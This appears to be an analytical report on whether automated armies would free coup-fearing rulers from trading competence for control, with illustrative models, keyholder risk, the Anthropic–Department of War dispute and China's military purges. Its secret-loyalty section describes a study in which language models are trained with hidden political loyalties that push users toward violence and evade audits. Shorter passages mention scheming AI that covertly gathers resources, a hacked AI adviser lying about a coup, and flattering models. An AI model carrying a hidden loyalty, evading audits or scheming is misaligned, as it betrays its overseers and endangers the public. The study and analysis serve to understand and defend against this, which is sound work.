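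### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows when automation would remove the trade-off and when it would actually make the ruler safer. All the numbers are invented. Let c be the army's competence, from 0 for a hopeless army to 1 for a perfect one. The ruler has to avoid a coup and then survive a threat from outside the government, such as a foreign invasion. With a hopeless army he survives that outside threat half the time, and with a perfect one he always does. His overall chance of survival is:

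survival = (1 − coup risk) × (0.5 + 0.5c)

Suppose the coup risk from a human army is 0.4c, so that a better army is also more dangerous to the ruler, an assumption McMahon and Slantchev would dispute. The ruler's chance of survival is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.6c − 0.4c²), which is highest when c is 0.75. At that level, the coup risk is 0.3 and his chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.61. A perfect army would lower it to 0.60, so he deliberately keeps his army worse than it could be.

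Automation lowers the coup risk to 0.1c in the most favourable case. The remaining risk comes from the few officers and guards who still have weapons. But other people, such as the designers, maintainers, operators, suppliers and holders of command codes, can change, direct, disable or withhold an automated force. These keyholders may also add risk, and the table compares two ways they might do so.

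| Army | Total risk from insiders | Best competence for the ruler | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.4c | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Automated, with no keyholder risk | 0.1c | 1 | 0.90 |
| Automated, with a fixed keyholder risk | 0.35 + 0.1c | 1 | 0.55 |
| Automated, with a keyholder risk that rises with competence | 0.5c | 0.5 | 0.56 |

If automation carries no keyholder risk, the ruler chooses a fully competent army, and his chance of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.90. About two-thirds of that gain comes from having fewer coups, since he would reach 0.81 even if he left competence at 0.75. The rest comes from no longer having to limit the army's competence.

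If the keyholder risk is fixed at 0.35, the best level of competence is still 1. The trade-off has gone, because making the army worse would do almost nothing to protect the ruler from his keyholders. But his chance of survival falls to 0.55, lower than with the human army. In this example, automation makes him safer only if the fixed keyholder risk is below about 0.29.

The trade-off comes back if keyholder risk rises with competence, which could happen because a better army is more useful to whoever seizes it. An engineer who takes control of an army that can capture cities might capture the capital, while he may not get far with a few clumsy robots. With a total risk of 0.5c, the ruler prefers a competence of only 0.5. He holds his machines back more than he held back his soldiers, and he is less safe than he was with the soldiers.

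Keyholder risk can rise a little without changing the ruler's choice. If the total keyholder risk is k times c, a perfect army remains his best option as long as k is at most one-third, because each improvement in the army removes more danger from outside than it adds from insiders. The trade-off therefore stops limiting the army's competence only if keyholder risk stays fixed or rises slowly with competence, and even then the ruler may be worse off than before.

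The result also depends on how dangerous the ruler's enemies are. Suppose he has peaceful neighbours and would survive the outside threat 80 per cent of the time even with a completely incompetent army, so the last part of the formula becomes 0.8 + 0.2c. With the same coup risk of 0.4c, his best human army is the completely incompetent one, which gives him a 0.80 chance of survival. A perfect automated army with no keyholder risk would give him 0.90. He gains much less from automation than the ruler with dangerous enemies, and a fixed keyholder risk of just over 0.10 would make him less safe than he was with the incompetent army.

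## Who would a ruler with an automated army still have to trust?

An automated army carries out any order its software accepts as genuine. If it is built to obey only the president, the software has to check a code or signed message, whereas a bodyguard would recognize him by sight. Anyone who can copy the code, alter the software or cut the communications link can therefore issue orders in the president's name or block his own.

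Something like this happened in the Soviet Union in August 1991. Plotters, including the defence minister, isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The defence minister had his own briefcase. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Machines that accepted the minister's orders might have stormed it.

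Engineers may well be able to build weapons that reliably follow valid orders, but it is harder to ensure that only the ruler can issue such orders or change the rules for what makes an order valid.

### The keyholders

Keyholders can threaten a ruler by redirecting the force against him, disabling it, refusing to do their part in running it, or withholding something it needs.

| Keyholders | What they could do |
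|---|---|
| Designers and trainers | Redirect the whole force by building in a hidden loyalty; refuse to build what the ruler wants |
| Maintainers | Disable machines through neglect or sabotage; redirect some by loading altered software |
| Operators | Refuse orders; misuse the machines they direct |
| Holders of command codes | Redirect the force with orders it accepts as genuine; withhold orders in a crisis |
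| Domestic firms | Withhold updates, parts or computing power; refuse to support certain uses |
| Foreign suppliers | Withhold parts, data or satellite links; disable machines through an update, perhaps because their own government tells them to |

A plotter could capture the palace with the ruler's own army only by redirecting it. Disabling the army may be enough to bring down the ruler if someone else has armed men nearby, just as a human army can do this by standing aside during an uprising.

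Withholding spare parts can work slowly because a government can stockpile them, while withholding a satellite signal, which can't be stockpiled, can work at once. After Iran's revolution in 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts for the country's American aircraft, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others and smuggling in parts. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet.

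### How keyholders differ from officers

A coup by officers usually needs many people. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 40 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away. The plot would stay secret about 13 per cent of the time. If three engineers could do the same job by hiding an instruction in the software, and each was just as likely to give the plot away, it would stay secret about 86 per cent of the time. A well-run company would require more than three people to approve a change to important software, but such safeguards work only while the people in charge of them are honest.

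Plots by keyholders would also be harder to detect. Officers have to move tanks, which the palace guard can spot by watching the roads. An engineer's sabotage looks much like ordinary work and can lie unused for years. It leaves evidence, though, because companies record changes to code and training data and investigators can search those records long afterward, while officers who conspire in person may leave no record.

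Rulers can usually replace an officer in a day, though perhaps with a worse one, and operators and mechanics are also fairly easy to replace. The designers of an advanced AI system may be hard to replace, and dismissing them does not remove anything they have hidden in it. If the system comes from a foreign supplier, the ruler can't arrest the supplier.

Coup leaders need the rest of the state to accept them quickly, which is harder for a keyholder than for a popular general. Few civil servants would take orders from an unknown programmer, so an engineer is more likely to help a general, a minister or the ruler's brother seize power than to seize it himself. This gives the ruler some protection, because he can watch the people who might plausibly replace him. The head of a large company or a foreign government may not need such a partner.

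### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty would be the most thorough way to redirect an army. The system could pass its tests and obey the ruler for years, until whoever it was secretly loyal to gave an order. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. However, one compromised system could supply the software for a whole army, whereas a spy ring has to recruit its members one at a time.

Forethought thinks the chief executive of an AI company could compromise military systems long before an army buys them. If AI systems did most of the company's research, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would design weapons. The army's inspectors might have weaker AI than the company, or no access to the training data and the model's internal workings. If one company were far ahead of the others,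 it might be the only one able to check its own products.

Forethought allows that inspectors may succeed, since detection methods will improve too. In April 2025, it thought that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing was very difficult, because the task still took so much human work.

A later paper, Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty. The researchers trained three sizes of an open language model to favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for example through political violence, in about 70 per cent of conversations. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the models misbehaved in at most one conversation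 in 100.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models. They used five techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of a confession for the model to finish. Auditors who did not know which politician benefited found nothing, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts. Without the name, an automated auditing program also could not reliably tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

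Even a 17 per cent success rate is useful, because an auditor can ask many times and the original models never produced a false alarm in these tests. A ruler could also work through a list of suspects, such as his brother, his defence minister and the supplier's chief executive, but the list might leave out the right name. The loyalty was also harder to find when the researchers mixed the harmful examples with a much larger amount of ordinary training data. At most 3 per cent of attempts then exposed it, even when the name was known.

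Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated samples of the data for anything worrying. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the total, although it made more mistakes at that level. These examples were fairly easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence. A careful conspirator would probably use data that looked harmless, and Lamerton and Roger cite other research in which models picked up traits from such data. They also cite controlled tests in which tools for examining a model's internal workings found hidden objectives that direct questions had not revealed.

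The results suggest that a ruler should insist on seeing the training data and the model itself instead of just testing the finished product. He would then have to trust the experts he needs to examine them. The models in the experiment only wrote text, so any conclusion about software that commands a brigade is an inference.

### Taking over an army by hacking

Hackers could take control of an automated army without having helped to build it, but they would need to steal the command codes or find flaws in the software. Forethought expects a coup of this kind to hit many systems at once, disabling some and using the others to seize power. This would be easier if most of the army's machines had the same flaws, which could happen if one company's AI had designed them in a hurry and reused its software. Hackers might also get into an AI adviser that many officers rely on and use it to tell them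 all that a coup had already succeeded.

Attackers have already used shared software to get into many organisations at once. In December 2020, the cybersecurity firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to a network management program made by the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, including several US government departments, though the hackers went on to spy on far fewer. The American government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Reading email is very different from directing tanks, but the case shows how widely one corrupted update can spread.

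Rulers could protect their machines by cutting them off from outside networks. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, tells ChinaTalk that effective autonomous weapons will generally not have data links or depend on distant computers. A supplier would then have trouble switching them off remotely, but so would the ruler, who could not call back a brigade that a treacherous minister had sent towards the palace.

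Vetting staff, putting locks on weapons and using several vendors could all reduce the danger from hackers and insiders, but the ruler would still have to trust the people who run these precautions.

### Systems that do not reliably obey

An AI system might also disobey without any human telling it to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of AI systems that companies use internally before anyone outside sees them. One concern is "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system to automate its AI research, and the system could gain access to more and more resources without anyone noticing. Forethought adds that a plotter might seize power with the help of a scheming system and later lose it to that system.

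Both reports describe future systems, and neither offers a case of an automated force that rebelled on its own. If one did, a ruler would have few of his usual remedies. He could not use bribes or ambassadorships abroad, as he might with human conspirators, and arresting the engineers would not make the machines obey.

If an automated brigade failed to carry out an order to defend the palace, the ruler might not know why. The cause could be jamming, a software fault, sabotage, a secret loyalty to someone else or some goal of the system's own. The people best able to tell him would be the system's designers and maintainers, who might have caused the problem or be afraid to admit a mistake.

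### The trade-off between competence and control

Governments already have trouble controlling the private experts who develop military AI. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state wants both highly capable experts and control over what they do, but cannot maximize both. Experts who work freely may do poor work for the state, refuse to develop what it wants or sell the results to its rivals. Strict control reduces these dangers but makes the experts less useful by limiting their independence.

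In this theory, the side of the trade-off a government favours depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the competition with other powers is. Fast change makes private experts more valuable, while strong foreign competition makes the government less willing to leave them alone. Combining the two factors gives four modes of control, and Johansen and Kruck match each to a period in American policy on autonomous weapons.

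| Technological change | Foreign competition | Mode of control | Period in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building: the state and private experts pool their resources | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation: firms follow voluntary guidelines with little enforcement | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building: the state develops its own expertise | Mid to late 2010s |
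| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation: the state buys from firms under binding rules, with monitoring and penalties | Early 2020s |

None of the first three modes satisfied the government for long. In the 2000s, the US Army treated Boeing as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a programme to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Pentagon leaders struggled to oversee the company, partly because the government had fewer skilled people, and the Army eventually cancelled the programme. When the Pentagon tried to build up its own expertise in the 2010s, private firms were better at attracting talent. By the early 2020s, the Pentagon was spending much more on AI contractors while tightening the rules, for example by keeping a list of vetted drones and components.

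This history supports the claim that control over experts is hard to get right. The explanation for the timing is less certain, because it rests on four periods in one country. Johansen and Kruck classify technological change in the middle to late 2010s as moderate, mainly because of trends in patents and computing power. But in 2016 an AI program beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design behind modern language models. On the other hand, the policy changes do not line up well with changes of party in the White House, which counts against the most obvious alternative explanation.

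The theory needs care when applied to autocracies, because Johansen and Kruck limit it to advanced democratic powers, although they expect China to face some version of the trade-off. They are also concerned with experts who shirk or misuse technology, whereas a dictator has to worry about experts who help overthrow him. He can threaten them in ways a democratic government can't, but able engineers may leave the country if he does. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies to losing control of AI, but supports this mostly with analogies to market crashes and pollution.

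Many rulers who fear coups have no advanced AI companies at home. Johansen and Kruck say the trade-off disappears when a state has too little private expertise to draw on. Such a ruler doesn't have to control domestic experts, but he has to depend on foreign ones, over whom he has even less control.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026, a supplier's conditions on military AI led to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the US Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Department used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. But Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

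In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a risk to the Department's supply chain, and three days later the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. One official cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The incident made the official worry that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

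Anthropic told the courts that it had no such power because it loses access to the software once the Department deploys it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). A federal judge in California accepted this argument in August and set aside one of Hegseth's two designations. According to her ruling, *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If so, changing suppliers would not remove the risk of hidden behaviour.

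In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one, under a law that defines risk more broadly. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The majority answered the argument about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department could not rely on models that "remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered subversion and deception, and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its own terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

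The court's point about new versions applies beyond this case. A supplier with no access to a deployed system still has power over a customer who needs the next version. A ruler could keep using the old one, but his enemies would keep improving their own systems.

The dispute is good evidence that a supplier can refuse certain uses of its product. Nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to redirect or disable a customer's forces, so the dispute is no evidence that suppliers do either. It was also public, and the Department gave itself six months to find replacements. Horowitz adds that the Pentagon was not trying to put language models in autonomous weapons at the time, so that part of the dispute concerned a possible future request.

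Replacing one supplier may not end the problem if engineers at other firms share its views. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits. A dictator could silence such a protest at a domestic firm, but not at a foreign one.

### Does a better army give keyholders more power?

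In the earlier numerical example, a ruler wanted a fully competent automated army only if the danger from keyholders rose slowly, or not at all, as the army improved. There are good reasons to think the danger would rise quickly. Thousands of mechanics can maintain a simple drone, but only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so a ruler who wants the best has less choice about whom to trust. An army with the latest technology also needs frequent updates, and each update gives someone a chance to tamper with it.

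More capable systems might also be better at hiding a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger installed one in models of three sizes, the largest about twenty times the size of the smallest. It was about equally easy to install in all three, and none was clearly easier to catch. But even the largest was far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so these results do not settle the question.

Better AI could instead reduce the danger. If AI systems could write, test and repair the army's software, the ruler would have far fewer engineers to fear. But he would first need an AI system he could trust, because a compromised one could build software that served whoever had compromised it. The supplier of that first system would therefore become the most important keyholder.

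The ruler could also watch a small group much more closely than an officer corps. In the example of the two plots, he would need about a 50 per cent chance of catching each of the three engineers to be as safe as he was with a 5 per cent chance of catching each of the 40 officers. A police state that can follow a few dozen people day and night might manage that. But an informer who understands officers' complaints may not understand an engineer's code, so the ruler would need skilled programmers among his spies.

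The danger probably rises with the system's quality while the technology is changing quickly, because the ruler must keep relying on the few people who understand the newest version. If progress slowed, he could have several teams inspect one good system over many years, train more people to maintain it and stop accepting updates. Even then, he would be protected only against problems the inspectors could find and were willing to report.

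## Would an automated army built by a distrustful ruler fight well?

A ruler who solved the problem of the keyholders would have an obedient army, but he would still need one that could fight. The argument for automation depends on machines supplying the skill his officers lack. But people would have to give those machines data, test them and correct their mistakes, and they might be afraid to report bad news under a distrustful ruler.

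The closest case is China, where Xi Jinping has removed most of his senior generals while his armed forces experiment with AI for many military tasks. China does not have an automated force, so its experience is mainly evidence about AI decision support.

### The purges in China

The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), normally has seven members, including Xi as chairman. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman who had fought against Vietnam in 1979, and Liu Zhenli, whose department planned operations. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who had spent his career in discipline inspection. The party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu in September. Zhang Shengmin was still the only member besides Xi when he joined the Politburo, the party's top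 governing body, in October, according to *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026).

The purges also reached far below the commission. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 missing or possibly purged. They identified the second group mostly from absences at important meetings, so it may include some officers who were not in trouble. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 leading posts had a permanent holder, and acting officers filled another 23.

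Routine operations continued, and China's military activity around Taiwan and in nearby seas increased in 2025. Complex exercises seem to have been disrupted more. In 2024, China launched two large exercises around Taiwan, each within four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025, the delays were 19 and 12 days, and the first exercise looked hastily organised. The number of exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and none of the six involved several services working together.

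This pattern fits Talmadge's view that coup-proofing damages complex operations more easily than basic tactics. But two delayed exercises are very little evidence. Lin, who works at the American think tank CSIS, accepts in its essay collection *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* that the delays may have had political causes.

China is also an imperfect example of coup-proofing. Established single-party states usually have less to fear from their officers, and the public charges against Zhang and Liu do not include plotting a coup. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking bribes. Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks* interprets the purges mainly as an attempt to secure absolute political control, while Taylor Fravel, one of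 the CSIS contributors, thinks Xi was also unhappy with his commanders' performance. Whatever Xi's motives, many of his commanders are now new to their posts and have seen their superiors purged.

### AI as a substitute for officers

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for companies to bid on in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to find submarines, choose targets, forecast unrest abroad and help commanders plan. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas quickly and expected some to fail.

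*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same researchers, argues that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may therefore be tempted to use AI decision support as an alternative to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. But the article warns that relying too heavily on computer analysis could lead China to misread foreign signals. It also notes that the PLA lacks much of the data it would need, partly because it has so little combat experience.

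The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy but weak evidence of why it wants it. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use similar software, and the PLA published all of these requests before Zhang and Liu fell, although the purges had begun by then. The requests also aren't evidence that any company delivered a working system.

Besides replacing officers, AI could strengthen the old controls on them. In one request, the PLA sought software to score the risk posed by personnel, based on the dangerous websites they had registered with. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA meant to monitor its own staff.

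### Lim's study of the army newspaper

The political scientist Jaehwan Lim doubts that AI can make up for the missing commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), Lim gathered more than 145,000 articles that the *PLA Daily*, the commission's official newspaper, published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control.

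Lim searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. Lim counted an article as supporting human authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

| Articles in the *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Give a human commander the final decision or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
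| Link AI to the quality or handling of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

Lim concludes that the newspaper insists on human command more often as it writes more about AI. But articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase in the second row probably comes from wider coverage. The newspaper has repeated the principle steadily, but the counts are poor evidence that it has become more insistent.

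Lim cautions that the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain phrases and cannot replace a close reading of each article. The newspaper also prints nothing without official permission, so it shows the position the PLA endorses, not what officers privately believe. It defends human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim points out that even this professional language could serve a political purpose by protecting the standing of the officer corps.

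If Xi is using AI to replace commanders, he is going against the PLA's stated position. Lim treats this as a reason to doubt that the effort will succeed. It seems a fairly weak obstacle, because an army can keep saying that commanders make the final decision even if they approve almost everything the software recommends. Xi also chairs the commission that controls the newspaper, so he could change the official position.

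### How false reports could mislead the machines

Lim's other argument is stronger, because it would apply even if every officer welcomed AI. It works in five steps:

1. Officers see their superiors disappear and conclude that reporting a failure is dangerous.
2. They report that their units are ready and their exercises succeeded, whether or not this is true.
3. Clerks enter these reports in the PLA's records of readiness, supplies and personnel.
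4. Developers use the records to train decision-support systems, or commanders feed new reports into systems already in use.
5. The systems produce recommendations based on false information, which leaders may trust more because a computer made them.

The first two steps are familiar from other armies whose rulers punish bad news. Thomas Christensen, another CSIS contributor, expects newly promoted Chinese officers to have a strong incentive to pass only good news up to Xi. There is some official evidence too, in disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 that Lim says warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim's main addition is the argument that false reports also reach the AI systems.

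Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of an army's 100 brigades are ready for war and their commanders report this correctly. Of the other 40 commanders, 30 are afraid to admit that their brigades aren't ready, so they report that they are. The planning software then has 90 brigades to choose from, a third of which aren't ready. If it picks five at random for an operation, the chance that all five are ready is about 12 per cent.

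A simple software correction for the lies would work only if every commander exaggerated by the same amount, and commanders probably exaggerate most where the truth is worst. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the problem either. Developers often test a system by comparing its predictions with records left out of its training data, but the same frightened officers would have written those records too. A system that wrongly predicted 90 ready brigades would match the records, so the error would go unnoticed until a war began.

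Lim applies this argument only to systems that depend on human reports. A system that finds ships in satellite images or tracks submarines by sound learns mostly from sensor data, so a colonel's inflated readiness report hardly affects it. The PLA is trying to buy both kinds, so purges could degrade its planning software while its targeting software keeps improving.

A fully automated force would depend less on human reports than today's PLA does, because its vehicles could record their own fuel, ammunition and faults. People would still have to certify that a factory's drones work, that mechanics did the repairs and that new software passed its tests. Fewer people would have the chance to lie to the ruler, but one lie about software could affect every machine that runs it.

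Lim also looked for signs that the PLA has noticed the problem. Well over 100 of the newspaper's articles discuss AI and data reliability together, and some are technically sophisticated. One warns that software trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. But no article connects bad data with officers who lie because they fear a purge.

Officers are silent on this either because they have not seen the connection or because they cannot publish a point that would blame Xi. Lim says open sources cannot settle which is true, but argues that an army cannot use its press to work on a problem it can't name there. The army might still work on the problem elsewhere. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, engineers and academics discussed obstacles to military AI, and they may write even more frankly in classified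 reports.

Lim's argument is plausible but remains a prediction. Lim cites evidence that Chinese officers falsify reports and that the PLA wants software that would use such reports, but no case of a Chinese AI system giving bad advice as a result. The purges might even improve some data, because corrupt officers and contractors also lie, especially about equipment they have sold or bought, and the purges removed some of them. Whether the records improve overall depends on whether fear of being purged leads to more false reports than corruption did.

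### Testing weapons and admitting failure

An army can have good data and still field a weapon that doesn't work. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly ever tested with a live warhead. The torpedo ran too deep, and its detonators often failed. Submarine captains reported both problems, but the office responsible for the weapon tended to blame the crews. In June 1942, an admiral had torpedoes fired through a fishing net to measure their depth, which confirmed that they ran too deep. The navy did not fix the last major fault until autumn 1943.

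The captains served a government that did not fear a coup, and they could contradict the experts without risking their lives, yet the repairs still took nearly two years. Under a ruler who treats failure as disloyalty, some captains would probably have kept quiet, much as Iraq's missile crews had reason to report a hit when they had missed. In an automated army, engineers face this problem instead of captains. An engineer who finds that the software cannot distinguish a decoy from a tank has to report it to a manager, who may already have told the ruler that the software works.

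Realistic testing also requires people to play the enemy and try to win. They would jam an automated brigade's links, blind its cameras and try tricks its designers did not expect. A ruler might fear these testers more than he fears most of his staff, because they would learn how to defeat his army. He could test in secret with a small trusted team, but they would probably find fewer faults.

### Adapting to the enemy in Ukraine

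The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how quickly an army with many drones has to learn. Most small drones depend on radio links, which the enemy tries to jam, so crews keep changing frequencies, antennas and software. Jammers cannot affect drones controlled through a thin optical cable, and by early 2025 Russian units were using these to attack the road supplying Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian units fielded more cable drones of their own and hung nets over supply roads. In February 2026, SpaceX blocked Starlink terminals that Ukraine had not registered, and Russian units that relied on smuggled ones had to find other ways to communicate.

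These machines still depend heavily on skilled people. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill. *China's AI Arsenal* similarly concludes that, for the PLA, training operators quickly, planning attacks and avoiding the destruction of friendly drones matter as much as the drones' technical capabilities.

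Ukraine gives its drone units a lot of freedom. Many repair and modify drones in their own workshops and deal directly with manufacturers. Under a scheme that expanded in 2025, units upload videos of their strikes, officials check the videos, and the units receive points to spend on equipment they choose. Crews therefore gain by providing honest evidence of what worked, and manufacturers learn what crews want. The scheme probably undervalues work that a camera cannot record.

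A ruler who distrusts his own people would find it hard to let engineers rewrite drone software near the front, because they may also be able to change whom the drones obey. Requiring approval from the capital for each change would make him safer, but it would also make the army less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy changes its jamming every six weeks. If engineers at the front need one week to respond, the drones work for five weeks out of six. If each fix also has to wait four weeks for approval, they work for only one.

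Russia's experience suggests that an autocrat can partly escape this dilemma. Vladimir Putin survived a mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group in 2023 and has kept tight control of his army. But in 2024 Russia's defence ministry set up a drone organisation called Rubicon and gave it good crews and equipment. Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone operators and supply vehicles, and develops methods for other units to copy. A ruler may need to let only one trusted organisation experiment freely, as Saddam did when he retrained the Republican Guard. This is slower than letting every unit experiment, but Ukrainian troops have found Rubicon very dangerous.

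AI might eventually do much of the adapting. If a drone could detect new jamming and rewrite its own software, the army would need fewer engineers at the front. But the ruler would then have to let his weapons change their software without human approval, or go back to the delays of requiring it.

### Deciding what is worth fighting for

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) describes AI mainly as a cheaper way to make predictions. A decision also needs data and judgement, which includes deciding which outcomes matter and how much. When predictions become cheap, they argue, good data and good judgement become more valuable. Their framework can be put in a small table:

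| | Aims are clear | Aims are hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can decide | People and machines should work together |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | People should decide |

Missile defence belongs at the top left of the table, because radar data are good and everyone agrees that the missile should be stopped. Political controls move other tasks down the table by making their data worse. They may also move tasks to the right, since a ruler who hides his intentions from his officers will have trouble stating them clearly enough for a machine.

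*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) also concludes that AI predictions tend to get worse when data are scarce or when politics distorts intelligence, and that war often combines the two. Johnson therefore expects junior leaders' initiative and creativity to remain critical.

Both arguments date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and AI systems now do a lot of work that seemed to need human judgement then. The argument about data has held up better than the argument about creativity, because a more capable system can detect contradictions between reports but can't always determine what happened.

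Even an excellent automated army could carry out a bad order, such as the tank attack that Anwar Sadat ordered in 1973 to help Syria, over his chief of staff's objections. An automated force might have lost fewer tanks, and software might have predicted the losses, but Sadat would still have had to decide whether helping Syria justified those losses. A ruler who replaces his generals with obedient machines may lose the people best able to argue with him about such decisions.

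An AI adviser could take over some of that role, since it has no career to protect. But developers often train AI systems partly on people's approval, which can reward agreement over accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Engineers whose safety depends on pleasing a dictator would have little reason to correct such flattery.

### Why a flawed automated army might still be an improvement

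A ruler would compare an automated army with the one he already has. If his commanders are cronies, his brigades never train together and every counterattack needs the palace's permission, even mediocre machines could be an improvement. The case for automation is therefore stronger than it appears from the objections, although the evidence for it varies with the kind of damage coup-proofing has done.

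The delays caused by centralised command are the easiest damage to repair. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the practice of letting subordinates choose how to carry out an order to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when battles became too large and fast to control from one place. Fast networks and AI could partly reverse that change. If one headquarters can direct 80 aircraft at once, a ruler can keep control at the centre with much less delay. The Chinese request is evidence that the PLA wants this ability, but it doesn't show that the PLA has it.

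Central control would still depend on communications that the enemy can attack, as happened to Iraq's air defences in 1991. Observers credited Ukraine's early success against Russia partly to the freedom of its junior commanders. *China Bets Big on Military AI* (Bresnick) suggests that the PLA's centralised habits may limit its use of AI decision support. A recommendation that reaches headquarters in seconds saves little time if three officials then have to approve it.

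Machines could also repair some of the damage from restricted information. Lim's distinction supports the case for automation here, because sensor data don't have to pass through a frightened officer. But they don't guarantee that the ruler gets an honest report. On 20 November 2025, Russia's chief of general staff told Putin that Russian troops had captured the Ukrainian town of Kupiansk. Three weeks later, Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself at the edge of the town. Both armies had drones over the area, but this did not prevent the Russian claim, which may have been propaganda rather than a lie to Putin.

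The evidence on restricted training is encouraging but comes mostly from narrow tasks. In 2020, an AI program beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. But when American engineers put AI pilots into a real aircraft, they changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights in 2022 and 2023. The aircraft went on to practise dogfights safely against a crewed F-16. Simulation did much of the training, but the project still needed real flights and engineers who reported what went wrong.

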